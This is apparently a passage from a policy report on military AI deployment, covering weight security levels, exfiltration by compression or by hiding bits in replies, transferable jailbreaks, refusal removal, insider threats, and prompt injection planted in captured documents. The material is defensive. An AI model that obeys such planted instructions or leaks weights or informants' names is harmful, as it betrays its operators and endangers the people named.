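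Research on civilian models shows that attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to develop inputs that overcame refusals, then tried those inputs on closed models. The inputs often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. One possible reason is that the open-weight models had been trained partly on ChatGPT's replies and so resembled GPT-3.5. A contractor's model built from an open-weight model resembles it much more closely, because it starts from the same weights. The models tested are old, but the finding is a good reason to expect at least some attacks developed on an open-weight model to work on a contractor's version of it.

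The contractor could keep the name of its base model secret. This might slow the enemy down, but it is not reliable protection, because the name could leak or the style of the replies could reveal it. Secrecy would also keep the operator from learning about newly discovered flaws. Public study helps the defender too, since the contractor can test for every published weakness in gpt-oss-20b and try to fix it before the enemy uses it.

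The operator can measure the risk by collecting known attacks on the base model, having a team develop new ones, and trying them all on both versions. If 40 of 50 attacks that fool the base model also fool the closed one, keeping its weights closed gives little protection against this kind of attack. If only five do, the contractor's training has probably helped, although an enemy with more time may find better attacks. The contractor should repeat the test whenever it changes the base model.

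### Safeguards that survive modification

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model has dangerous knowledge. Some researchers therefore filter dangerous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns what they contain.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models on text with material related to biological threats filtered out, then training them further to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,500 novels. Filtering held up better than the other defences in all but one of the comparisons. Attacks on the models' internal numbers were surprisingly effective, but only when the researchers measured the knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

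The researchers also compared filtering with tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a finished model fail whenever it deals with a forbidden subject. When they trained both kinds of model further on harmless Wikipedia articles, the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats, but the tamper-resistant safeguards weakened. An operator could therefore damage such a safeguard by accident while teaching a model about supply forms. Combining the two methods gave stronger protection than either alone. Tamper-resistant training is still fragile. In May 2026, Kuo, Yadav and Smith reported that simple attacks could defeat defences meant to protect open-weight models from hostile fine-tuning.

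*Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information included in a request, so a terrorist who already has the right document could ask for help understanding it. A foreign weapons laboratory could fine-tune the model on far more than 300 million tokens and has experts who know the missing material, so filtering is likely to be a bigger obstacle for amateurs than for states.

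Filtering training data may also work less well for cyberattacks. According to Colville, Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data before training a model that still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark. This is one result on one benchmark, but there is a plausible explanation. A developer can leave out the specialised facts that making a pathogen depends on, but breaking into a computer depends heavily on understanding ordinary software, and a model trained without that knowledge couldn't program.

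Armed forces often need material that has been filtered out of a model's training data, such as information about explosives for a bomb-disposal team. The team could keep its manuals in a protected library and let a filtered model look up passages to use in its answers. An enemy who captured the model's weights without the library would gain less. The team would first have to check that this setup is as accurate as a model trained on the subject.

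### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing a model, a developer can modify it as an attacker might and test what it can then do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The modified model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that publication would add little risk and released the weights.

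Not every release is tested this thoroughly. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks in 2026 for additional safety testing, but Anthropic still got past its safeguards with relatively simple techniques, The Straits Times reported. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, a model Anthropic restricts because of fears of misuse. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Testing a model only with its refusals in place does not show what it can do once someone removes them.

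OpenAI's comparison with models already available is reasonable for a single release, because one more model makes little difference to a terrorist who can already download an equally good one. But the argument is weaker when every developer uses it in turn. Each new model might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so no developer would find a reason to withhold its model, yet after ten releases the total increase could be large. A developer can avoid this problem by also checking its model against a fixed limit, such as whether a modified copy could guide a novice through making a particular weapon.

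An armed force that wants to publish a military model should make the same two comparisons. It should give a modified copy to a team playing the enemy and see what the team can do with it that it couldn't do with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. If the force trained the model only on manuals that anyone can download, the advantage may be small. If the training material included unpublished tactics or reports on the force's own equipment, the team should try to extract that information, because an enemy will have unlimited time to do the same.

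## Protecting a closed military model from theft and misuse

An armed force that keeps its military model closed has to prevent unauthorized people from gaining access to it. An intruder who breaks into an account on a civilian chatbot still has to get past the model's refusals. If the operator of a military model has removed most of its refusals so that analysts can work, an intruder gets the same answers the analysts do. Safety then depends mostly on access control, meaning any measure that limits who may use the model, hold its weights or change it. FitzGerald and colleagues, who want military models to answer every legitimate military question, argue that such models need state-of-the-art security even if they were trained only on public material.

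An intruder with a stolen account can query the model only until an administrator closes the account. If someone steals the weights, neither the administrator nor the vendor can shut off that copy. The thief can query it as much as his computers allow, modify it, and share it with others.

How much a thief gains depends on where the model came from. A vendor's most advanced model could give him abilities he can't get elsewhere. A copy of EdgeRunner 20B would give him gpt-oss-20b, which he could have downloaded for free, plus whatever the military training added. The missing refusals help him little in either case, because he could remove them himself. An operator should therefore decide how heavily to guard a contractor's model based on what the contractor taught it.

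### Foreign intelligence services and the weights

The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND interviewed more than thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

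| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, logs of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes copying the weights difficult, an insider-threat programme |
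| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Encryption while the model runs, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

A military model is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, so its operator should aim for at least SL4. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

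*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later extended the scale, renaming the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", and adding five more for protecting know-how. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A contractor could keep its weights secure and still lose its training method if an engineer says too much at a conference.

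*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5, the top security level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and aims to make it possible for AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

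AI companies appear to be some way from meeting the draft standard. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the task force behind it guessed that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. A 2026 newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put them at roughly SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, not audits. If they are about right, a vendor's own servers may be the easiest place to steal a model that the Pentagon also keeps on a classified network. Because a thief needs only one copy, an operator should ask for a list of every copy before approving a closed model, including backups and the ones engineers use for testing, and assess the security of the worst-protected one.

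#### Encryption and hardware checks

Encrypting the stored weights makes a stolen disk useless without the key. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine then can copy them from its memory. Confidential computing removes much of this risk because the processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip, which even the server's administrator can't read.

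Confidential computing works only if the right software is running on the chip. Before a key server releases the decryption key, it requests a signed statement from the chip of what software it has loaded. If somebody has changed the software, the statement doesn't match and the server withholds the key. In 2024, RAND's experts strongly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but they did not consider it ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends partly on a separate processor.

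#### Slow theft over a network

RAND assumed that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes them awkward to smuggle out. Thiergart and colleagues propose adding a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that stealing them would take too long even if every other defence failed. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows would have to carry it on encrypted disks.

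Compression weakens this defence. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress a model much further than a company that has to run it, because the thief can repair the damage with extra training afterwards. They estimate that a thief could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 or more. The theft takes T days, where T is the compressed size divided by the amount the thief can smuggle out per day. If the defenders have a chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>.

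If stealing the weights would take 200 days without compression and the defenders had a 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief would succeed about 13% of the time. Compressing the weights sixteenfold would shorten the theft to 12.5 days and raise the chance of success to 88%. Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on small models, so operators should not rely on the exact factor, but they should base any limit on outgoing data on the size of a heavily compressed file.

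A thief who controls the server but can get data out only through the model's replies can hide pieces of the weights in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting and monitoring outgoing traffic, releasing only replies that match an incoming request, and checking the identity of privileged users. The operator can also have a trusted computer repeat some of the calculations to check whether the model would have produced the replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a version of this check on four models. The check caught crude attacks quickly but sometimes missed careful ones that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or piece of a word) over 250 replies.

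A rate of 0.03 bits per token is far too slow for stealing the weights, since a 500-token reply carries only 15 bits. EdgeRunner Medium's 24 billion weights take up about 48 gigabytes at two bytes each, so even after sixteenfold compression the thief would need about 1.6 billion replies. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 18 replies. A thief could therefore steal an encrypted disk containing the weights and leak its key through the chatbot, so the operator should keep keys on a machine that the model's server can't read.

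The same 48 gigabytes fit on a memory stick, so for a small military model, guards, locked server rooms and blocked USB ports may matter more than any limit on the network. Brown and colleagues also recommend watermarking, which slightly changes the weights so that a copy can be identified. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but if each site's copy has a different one, investigators who find a stolen copy can tell which site it came from.

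### People who already have access

An employee with an account can reach the model without breaking in. RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. An operator that wants protection from its own staff therefore needs at least SL3.

Access to a restricted model can spread easily, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and that the group used that person's credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group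 guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from another company. Anthropic had approved only about 40 companies, but a security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people in them probably had access.

Anthropic had no sign that the intruders had gone beyond the contractor's environment. The intruders could use Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. The case shows why operators should count individual people, including contractors' staff, rather than organisations when they report how many users they have approved. They should also close each person's account on the day that person changes jobs.

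Giving each role only the permissions it needs limits what one person can do. For example, if only the bomb-disposal office has an edited model, a hostile travel clerk can't use it. The same principle applies to the people who run the system. Separation of duties means dividing a dangerous task so that nobody can complete it alone.

| Role | Can do | Can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Ask questions and search documents for assigned work | Export large numbers of documents |
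| Administrator | Open and close accounts | Grant access to the least restricted model |
| Model engineer | Test new versions | Copy the weights or install a version |
| Security reviewer | Read the logs | Delete or alter them |

In this arrangement, an engineer who wants to steal the weights has to recruit someone from another team. RAND also recommends that staff work with the weights through software that answers requests but offers no way to copy the file. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with direct access to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought that impractical or unnecessary. A military operator that only runs a finished model has a stronger case for such a limit than a laboratory whose researchers change the weights every day.

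Careless users need different controls from hostile ones. MeriTalk reports that human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI. The company had approved WhatsApp but not the AI inside it. A warning at the moment of uploading might have prevented the mistake, which a log would only have recorded.

### Seventeen hostile users

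Refusals also offer some protection against insiders, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a portal has 1.7 million users, like GenAI.mil in August 2026, and that one in 100,000 (an invented share) is hostile. Suppose also that each of these 17 people tries ten times to get help with something harmful.

If the model refuses 97% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses all ten is 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 74%. About 26% of the hostile users, four or five people, will get at least one answer. If it refuses only 30% of attempts, the chance of ten refusals is about 6 in a million, so nearly all 17 will get an answer. FitzGerald and colleagues measured refusal rates close to these two for gpt-oss-20b and a moderately edited EdgeRunner 20B. But the veterans' questions were legitimate, and a model might refuse hostile ones more or less often.

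Even with the model that refuses 97% of attempts, the chance that all 170 attempts by the 17 people fail is only about half a per cent. High refusal rates reduce the number of hostile users who get help, but they can't protect information that would do great harm if even one person obtained it.

#### Why real attempts are not independent

A model that has refused a question once will probably refuse it again if the user repeats it word for word. In the extreme case, the model always answers 3% of questions and never answers the rest. Someone who asked the same question ten times would then have a 3% chance of getting an answer, rather than the 26% chance that ten independent attempts would give.

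Hostile users can also learn from a refusal. In the counter-terrorism pilot test, claiming to be a researcher worked more than twice as often as stating a harmful purpose. A user who discovers this on the third attempt will do much better on the remaining seven, and can pass the wording that worked to the other 16. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 26%. An operator could get a better estimate by giving each member of a test team ten attempts and letting them reword their requests, as a real attacker would.

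#### What a log adds

Without a log, a user can retry after a refusal with no consequences. Suppose the operator adds a monitor that flags one hostile attempt in five and locks the account at once. If the model refuses 97% of hostile attempts, the share of hostile users who get an answer falls from 26% to about 12%, because many are locked out before they succeed. If the model refuses 30%, the share falls only to about 92%, because most hostile users get an answer on their first attempt. Refusals give the monitor more chances to catch hostile users before they get an answer. An operator that removes refusals should expect its logs to help it find hostile users and limit how much they obtain, but seldom to prevent the first harmful answer.

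Locking accounts automatically would also be disruptive. If the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary request in a thousand, and the honest users make ten requests each, nearly 17,000 of them will get at least one flag. A reviewer could instead wait for two flags from the same person before investigating.

| Rule for investigating | Hostile users found, of 17 | Honest users investigated |
|---|---|---|
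| At least one flag in ten requests | About 15 | About 17,000 |
| At least two flags in ten requests | About 11 | About 76 |

The second rule misses four more hostile users but leaves a list short enough for a small team to review. These figures also assume that flags are independent, but real flags would cluster. A bomb-disposal officer might trigger the monitor every morning, so reviewers should compare people with colleagues in the same job. They should also look for behaviour that doesn't fit the job, such as a travel clerk asking about detonators, even if the model refused to answer.

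A log is useful only if the hostile user can't alter it. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware protection so that even an intruder with full control of the server can't erase the logs. The operator also needs staff with time to read them.

### A laptop in enemy hands

RAND's SL2 measures include keeping the weights on servers rather than local devices. A force that puts a model on a laptop in a vehicle gives up that protection, however good its other security. It has to plan for an enemy who can take the laptop to a laboratory and work on it for months.

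Disk encryption helps most if the laptop is switched off when the enemy finds it. A running laptop has the weights and perhaps some documents unencrypted in memory, and an enemy soldier who seizes it while the user is logged in can query the model. Automatic locking after a short period reduces this risk but may infuriate a crew under fire.

A security chip can hold the encryption key, allow only a few guesses at the password, and refuse to release the key if someone has changed the software. This stops most casual attackers, but it may not stop a state laboratory that can open the chip or measure its electrical signals. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips leave physical attacks out of their threat models, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a chip sold with "confidential computing" will protect the data in a captured device. They want tamper-resistant hardware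 wherever decrypted data is held, but their standard is for guarded data centres, and a vehicle is much harder to protect.

Remote wiping is a useful last resort if the device can still receive a message. An administrator sends a command that makes the laptop delete its encryption key. This takes a moment, whereas overwriting 48 gigabytes takes minutes. An enemy who knows about the command will block it by putting the laptop in a metal box or removing its radio. On an air-gapped network, the administrator may have no way to send the command.

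The device could instead delete its key after a set time without contact, for example 72 hours. An enemy who captured it unlocked would still have three days to use it, and a friendly patrol cut off for four days would lose the model. An enemy might also stop the clock by disconnecting the power. Requiring a fresh approval at every start-up would help, but a patrol without a connection couldn't restart its own laptop. The right limit depends on the unit. A headquarters vehicle that is normally connected can have a short limit, while a reconnaissance team may need several weeks and should carry less sensitive material.

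The most reliable way to limit the damage from a lost device is to put less on it. A medic's laptop needs medical references but not reports on enemy radar. Keeping sensitive manuals in a separate library, as a bomb-disposal team might with a filtered model, also helps because the operator can choose the documents for each mission and delete them afterwards. The operator can also keep the conversation history short and copy the logs to headquarters whenever there is a connection. After a loss, the unit should report which model version and documents were on the laptop, so that headquarters can cancel the laptop's credentials and assume that the enemy has the model and documents.

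### Instructions hidden in documents

An outsider might influence a model without access to the computer it runs on. Suppose an intelligence unit uses a model to summarise captured documents. The enemy leaves behind a supply report with a line in tiny white type instructing any AI that reads it to say the depot is empty. The model receives the analyst's request and the document as one long text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material to summarise. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection.

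Planted instructions are more dangerous when the model works as an agent. An analyst may ask only for a summary, but if the model can also search personnel files and send messages, a planted instruction might cause it to find the names of local informants and send them to an outside address. Some models are much easier to divert than others, as CAISI found when it compared DeepSeek's with American ones, so an operator should test for this before choosing a model. Removing refusals could increase the risk, because a model trained to refuse might sometimes have refused such an instruction.

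RAND's security levels don't assure protection against prompt injection, because RAND studied the theft of weights and included prompt injection only when it lets the attacker run code. Even on a completely isolated network, a false statement in a captured report could distort a model's output if an analyst brought the report in.

Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until automated checks and human reviewers have cleared it. They concede that reliably detecting malicious instructions is an unsolved research problem and that the best available defences are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Screening will catch clumsy attempts, such as instructions hidden in white text, but a clever instruction can look like an ordinary sentence.

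The operator should therefore limit what a deceived model can do. The model that reads captured documents should have no access to informants' names and no ability to send messages. If the work requires both, a person should approve each message after seeing its full text and destination. An agent should never have more permissions than the analyst it works for, or a planted instruction could make it open files that the analyst can't.

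These limits would stop the leak of names but not the false report about the depot. The summary should therefore link every important claim to its source page, and the analyst should check the claims that affect a decision. The operator can test both defences by planting harmless instructions in sample documents, such as a request to add a particular word to the summary, and counting how often the model follows them.

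### Secrets assembled from harmless data

A model can also reveal a secret by combining documents that don't individually contain it. In November 2026 MeriTalk quoted an example from Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for the technology company Broadcom. An armed force gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans, each properly protected. A user then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer would list the force's weak points.

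Lee's example is hypothetical, and his company benefits from such worries, but intelligence officers were piecing together secrets from scraps long before AI. A cancelled leave roster, a large fuel order and a delivery of cold-weather clothing might each be trivial but together could reveal where a battalion is going. A person would need days to find and connect them, while a model with access to all three could do it in seconds for a user who doesn't know the result is sensitive.

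Ordinary permissions don't prevent this, because they apply to each document separately. A supply officer may be allowed to read every file in Lee's example but not to know what the files reveal together. The operator could limit which collections a single question can search, and require a specific reason for combining supply records with deployment plans. This makes the model less useful, since people often want one in order to combine sources. A planning staff might instead use few restrictions and treat everything its model produces as secret until someone has reviewed it.

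Blocking individual questions is less effective, because a patient user can ask about fuel on Monday and clothing on Thursday, then combine the answers. To notice this, reviewers would have to look at a user's questions over several weeks. Before connecting a new collection of data, the operator could ask a few intelligence officers to act as the enemy and spend a day learning what they can from the combined system. If they can work out the battalion's destination, the operator should restrict the combination or move the whole system to a more highly classified network.

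## Choosing where the model runs and who holds its weights

An operator that moves its work to a more highly classified network may find that its vendor doesn't offer the model there. Classification is one of several conditions that narrow the choice between the five arrangements. The conditions below start with those that eliminate the most options. Maintenance comes last because an operator without engineers can often hire some. This order works best when applied to one task at a time, since a force that picks a single model for both its clerks and its medics will probably choose badly for one of them.

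| Question | Answer that narrows the choice | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Must the task work without a connection? | Yes | Weights on the device or on a local server |
| How much capability does it need? | More than the best acceptable open-weight model has | A closed model from a vendor |
| What harm would a wrong answer, a refusal or a leak do? | A leak would be grave | Weights, requests and logs inside the operator's own network |
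| How costly would losing the supplier be? | Work would stop within days | Weights the operator can keep, or a second model ready to use |
| Must allies share the model? | Yes | An open-weight model, or a vendor able to serve every ally |
| Who can maintain it? | Nobody on the staff | A vendor or contractor |

A task's requirements sometimes conflict. If it needs the best closed model and also has to work on a laptop in a trench, no arrangement can meet both, so the operator has to narrow the task.

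### Working without a connection

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for running a model locally. An enemy can destroy the data centre or the network leading to it, and security rules can keep classified data off public networks. A server in a guarded building satisfies the security rules and can run a much larger model than a laptop. A unit needs the weights in its vehicle only if it may lose its network connection.

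A unit could find out which tasks need a local model by disconnecting from the network for a day during an exercise and recording what stopped. Urgent work, such as caring for a casualty, would need one, while a supply return can usually wait until the evening.

Local hardware also determines how long people wait for a reply. FitzGerald and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b at 262 tokens per second on a high-end gaming graphics card, 95 on a MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. They assume an average reply of about 2,600 tokens, including the model's reasoning. A reply of that length would take 10 seconds on the gaming card, which is faster than GPT-5, but nearly two minutes on the MacBook Air.

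### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports a similar or slightly longer lag in cyberattack skills, but warns against applying this result to other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates.

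| Estimate | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
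| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models' lag of a few months matters little for many office tasks. If a closed model from last spring could already fill in travel forms reliably, an open-weight model can probably do so now. Approval can also take longer than the lag. Defense One reported that ChatGPT Mil went through months of security testing before it opened. An operator that could approve an open-weight model faster might therefore lose little by choosing it.

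An open-weight model that is only a few months behind closed models can still be much less capable on the hardest tasks. AISI's comparison put GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, level with closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, two newer closed models had made some of the largest gains in cyber skill that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match those gains on the same schedule. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, which replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open-weight model, still trailed those closed models by a wide margin in writing working exploits.

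Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An operator could use part of the savings to run the cheaper model several times on the same task, though this helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right.

#### Buyers who exclude Chinese models

These estimates understate the gap for most Western armed forces, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6 scored about 152. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 141, roughly the same as closed models from early 2025. Both scores are uncertain by several points, but an operator that relied on gpt-oss-120b was probably more than a year behind the frontier, rather than four months.

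Newer American models have narrowed this gap without closing it. Reflection AI, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, unveiled an open-weight model called Beam in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Beam scored 80.1 on a test of command-line work, against 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Reflection took its rivals' scores from other evaluators, so small differences mean little, but on a software engineering test Beam was almost 30 points behind DeepSeek.

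#### Whether a small military model can match a large civilian one

EdgeRunner claims that military training can make up for a model's small size. It compared EdgeRunner 20B with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, each at three reasoning settings. Of the twelve comparisons, EdgeRunner 20B scored higher in three, GPT-5 scored higher in two, and seven showed no clear difference.

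The company tested its own product. It wrote the questions and keeps them and the absolute scores private, though it invites American service members and civil servants to audit them. A third company's model graded the answers. Three of the four question sets came from an adapted version of the automated process that generated the training data. The researchers removed close matches, but questions in a familiar style could still favour their model.

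An inconclusive result also doesn't show that two models are equally good. The cyber set has only 142 questions. At the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a large difference.

The models apparently had to answer without the manuals, so the comparison is decent evidence that a small model can learn a field's facts well enough to compete with a much larger one. It is weak evidence of how well a small model would read a captured report or plan a convoy, because in those tasks the model is given the facts and the difficulty is in reasoning about them.

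### Which mistake does the most harm

An operator may have to choose between a model that refuses more and one that gives more wrong answers. Suppose that in 1,000 requests a closed model gives 40 wrong answers and 100 refusals, while an edited open-weight model gives 60 wrong answers and 10 refusals. Choosing the edited model means accepting 20 more wrong answers to avoid 90 refusals. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a refusal (90 ÷ 20). An operator can replace these invented figures with results from its own test and ask the people who do the work how many refusals do as much harm as one wrong answer.

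For intelligence work, the ratio could be very high. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* recounts that in spring 2026 an AI-assisted report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, said that an analyst appeared to have used an ordinary chatbot to help write the report. In a case like this, a refusal would have delayed the analyst by an hour. The article also promotes the smaller military models that Saltsman's company sells, so its details deserve caution.

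Leaks are too rare for a test to measure, so they can't be included in this calculation. It is more practical to decide which information must never leave the operator's network and rule out any arrangement that would send it elsewhere.

### Losing a supplier

Replacing a model can take months. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, the fast-tracked migration was due to end about seven months after the removal order, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

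By then, the department had found other suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with technology companies to put their AI on its secret and more highly classified networks. The War Department's release now names eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of them were still finalising the details that day. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) counted seven, as the first announcement did. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

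Michael told CNBC that the department had learned "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said it had deliberately signed up makers of both closed and open models, along with infrastructure companies, and called the open models a new effort. Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, its family of open-weight models, according to TechSpot. Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed, so the Pentagon had agreed to use a model that nobody outside the company could test. In mid-October, Reflection published the weights of its model Beam and the recipes for its post-training (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). The recipes could help an operator repeat post-training to change what the model refuses.

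Michael's argument is sound, but the eight companies are less independent than they appear on the list. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle host other companies' models. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, which also gets computing power from SpaceX, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). If Nvidia lost interest in open-weight models, both of the Pentagon's new open suppliers could suffer.

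An operator that already had an open model's weights could keep using them but might not get a successor. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that American open releases are voluntary and one-off, so nobody can plan around the next one.

A contract with a second supplier is little use when the first one disappears unless the operator has practised switching. The operator could run its own test on the second model after every update and have one office use that model for a week each quarter. It should also store its standing instructions and document library in a form that any model can use.

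#### Contractors that tune open-weight models

Contractors have begun to market open weights as a way to avoid depending on a vendor. Edwards (2026), in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*, reported in June that Palantir was offering American agencies software that would let them run and control Nemotron models themselves. In an October press release, Palantir (2026) described how L3Harris, an arms manufacturer, was tuning open models with its own data. L3Harris executive Heidi Wood said that in a few days the company had outperformed the leading AI laboratories in its own tests and cut costs by 95%. In December, Salesforce launched a product that it says lets agencies train open-weight models inside classified and air-gapped networks, according to Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries*.

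All of these are companies' claims about their own work. Wood did not say which tasks L3Harris had tested or which models it had beaten. Salesforce gives figures for one example, a Nemotron model whose detection rate for wildfires rose from 26% to 88.4% after tuning, but it ran the test itself, and spotting smoke in satellite images is a narrow task. The results are plausible because tuning helps most on narrow tasks. A buyer should ask for a trial on its own data. It should also note that all three companies use Nemotron, so buying from two of them would still leave it with only one source of base models.

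### Sharing a model with allies

Allies can share an open-weight model by downloading the same file and comparing checksums. Each can then tune its copy on its own secret manuals without showing them to the others. The copies also inherit the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on the rest.

A closed model is available only where its vendor is willing and legally able to operate. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models. That should worry any ministry outside the United States that relies on an American service, because the order came from a government with which the ministry has no contract. An ally could reduce the risk of losing access by insisting on a copy of the weights inside its own network.

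Earlier in 2026, Reflection took part in a deal, brokered by the US government, to build "sovereign" AI in South Korea, meaning systems under the country's own control. The Straits Times' account doesn't suggest that the deal is military, but a defence ministry could use the same arrangement, having a foreign company build the model and keeping the weights itself. A country can also use a vendor's closed model for one kind of work and its own model for another. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, a vendor of closed models, has cyber defence partnerships in South Korea, Japan and Germany.

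Allies often don't need to share a model. If a multinational headquarters only has to exchange summaries, each country can use its own model and share the documents it produces. Sharing a model becomes important when several countries' staff work in one system, or when one ally can't afford to run its own.

### Who can maintain it

A team can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, but it needs skill to tune the model well. FitzGerald and colleagues conducted more than 40 full training runs to make EdgeRunner 20B, and some went badly. Two otherwise similar runs used learning rates (which control how far each training step moves the weights) that differed by a factor of ten. The model trained at the higher rate made between four and five times as many errors on infantry questions, which someone without experience might have blamed on the base model.

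After installation, somebody still has to fix faults, repeat the tests and replace the model when it falls too far behind. An operator with two engineers should probably run an unmodified open-weight model or buy a service, because it will struggle to maintain the whole system when one engineer leaves. If it hires a contractor to tune the model, it should obtain the weights and the training data so that another contractor could take over.

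### A personnel assistant on an unclassified network

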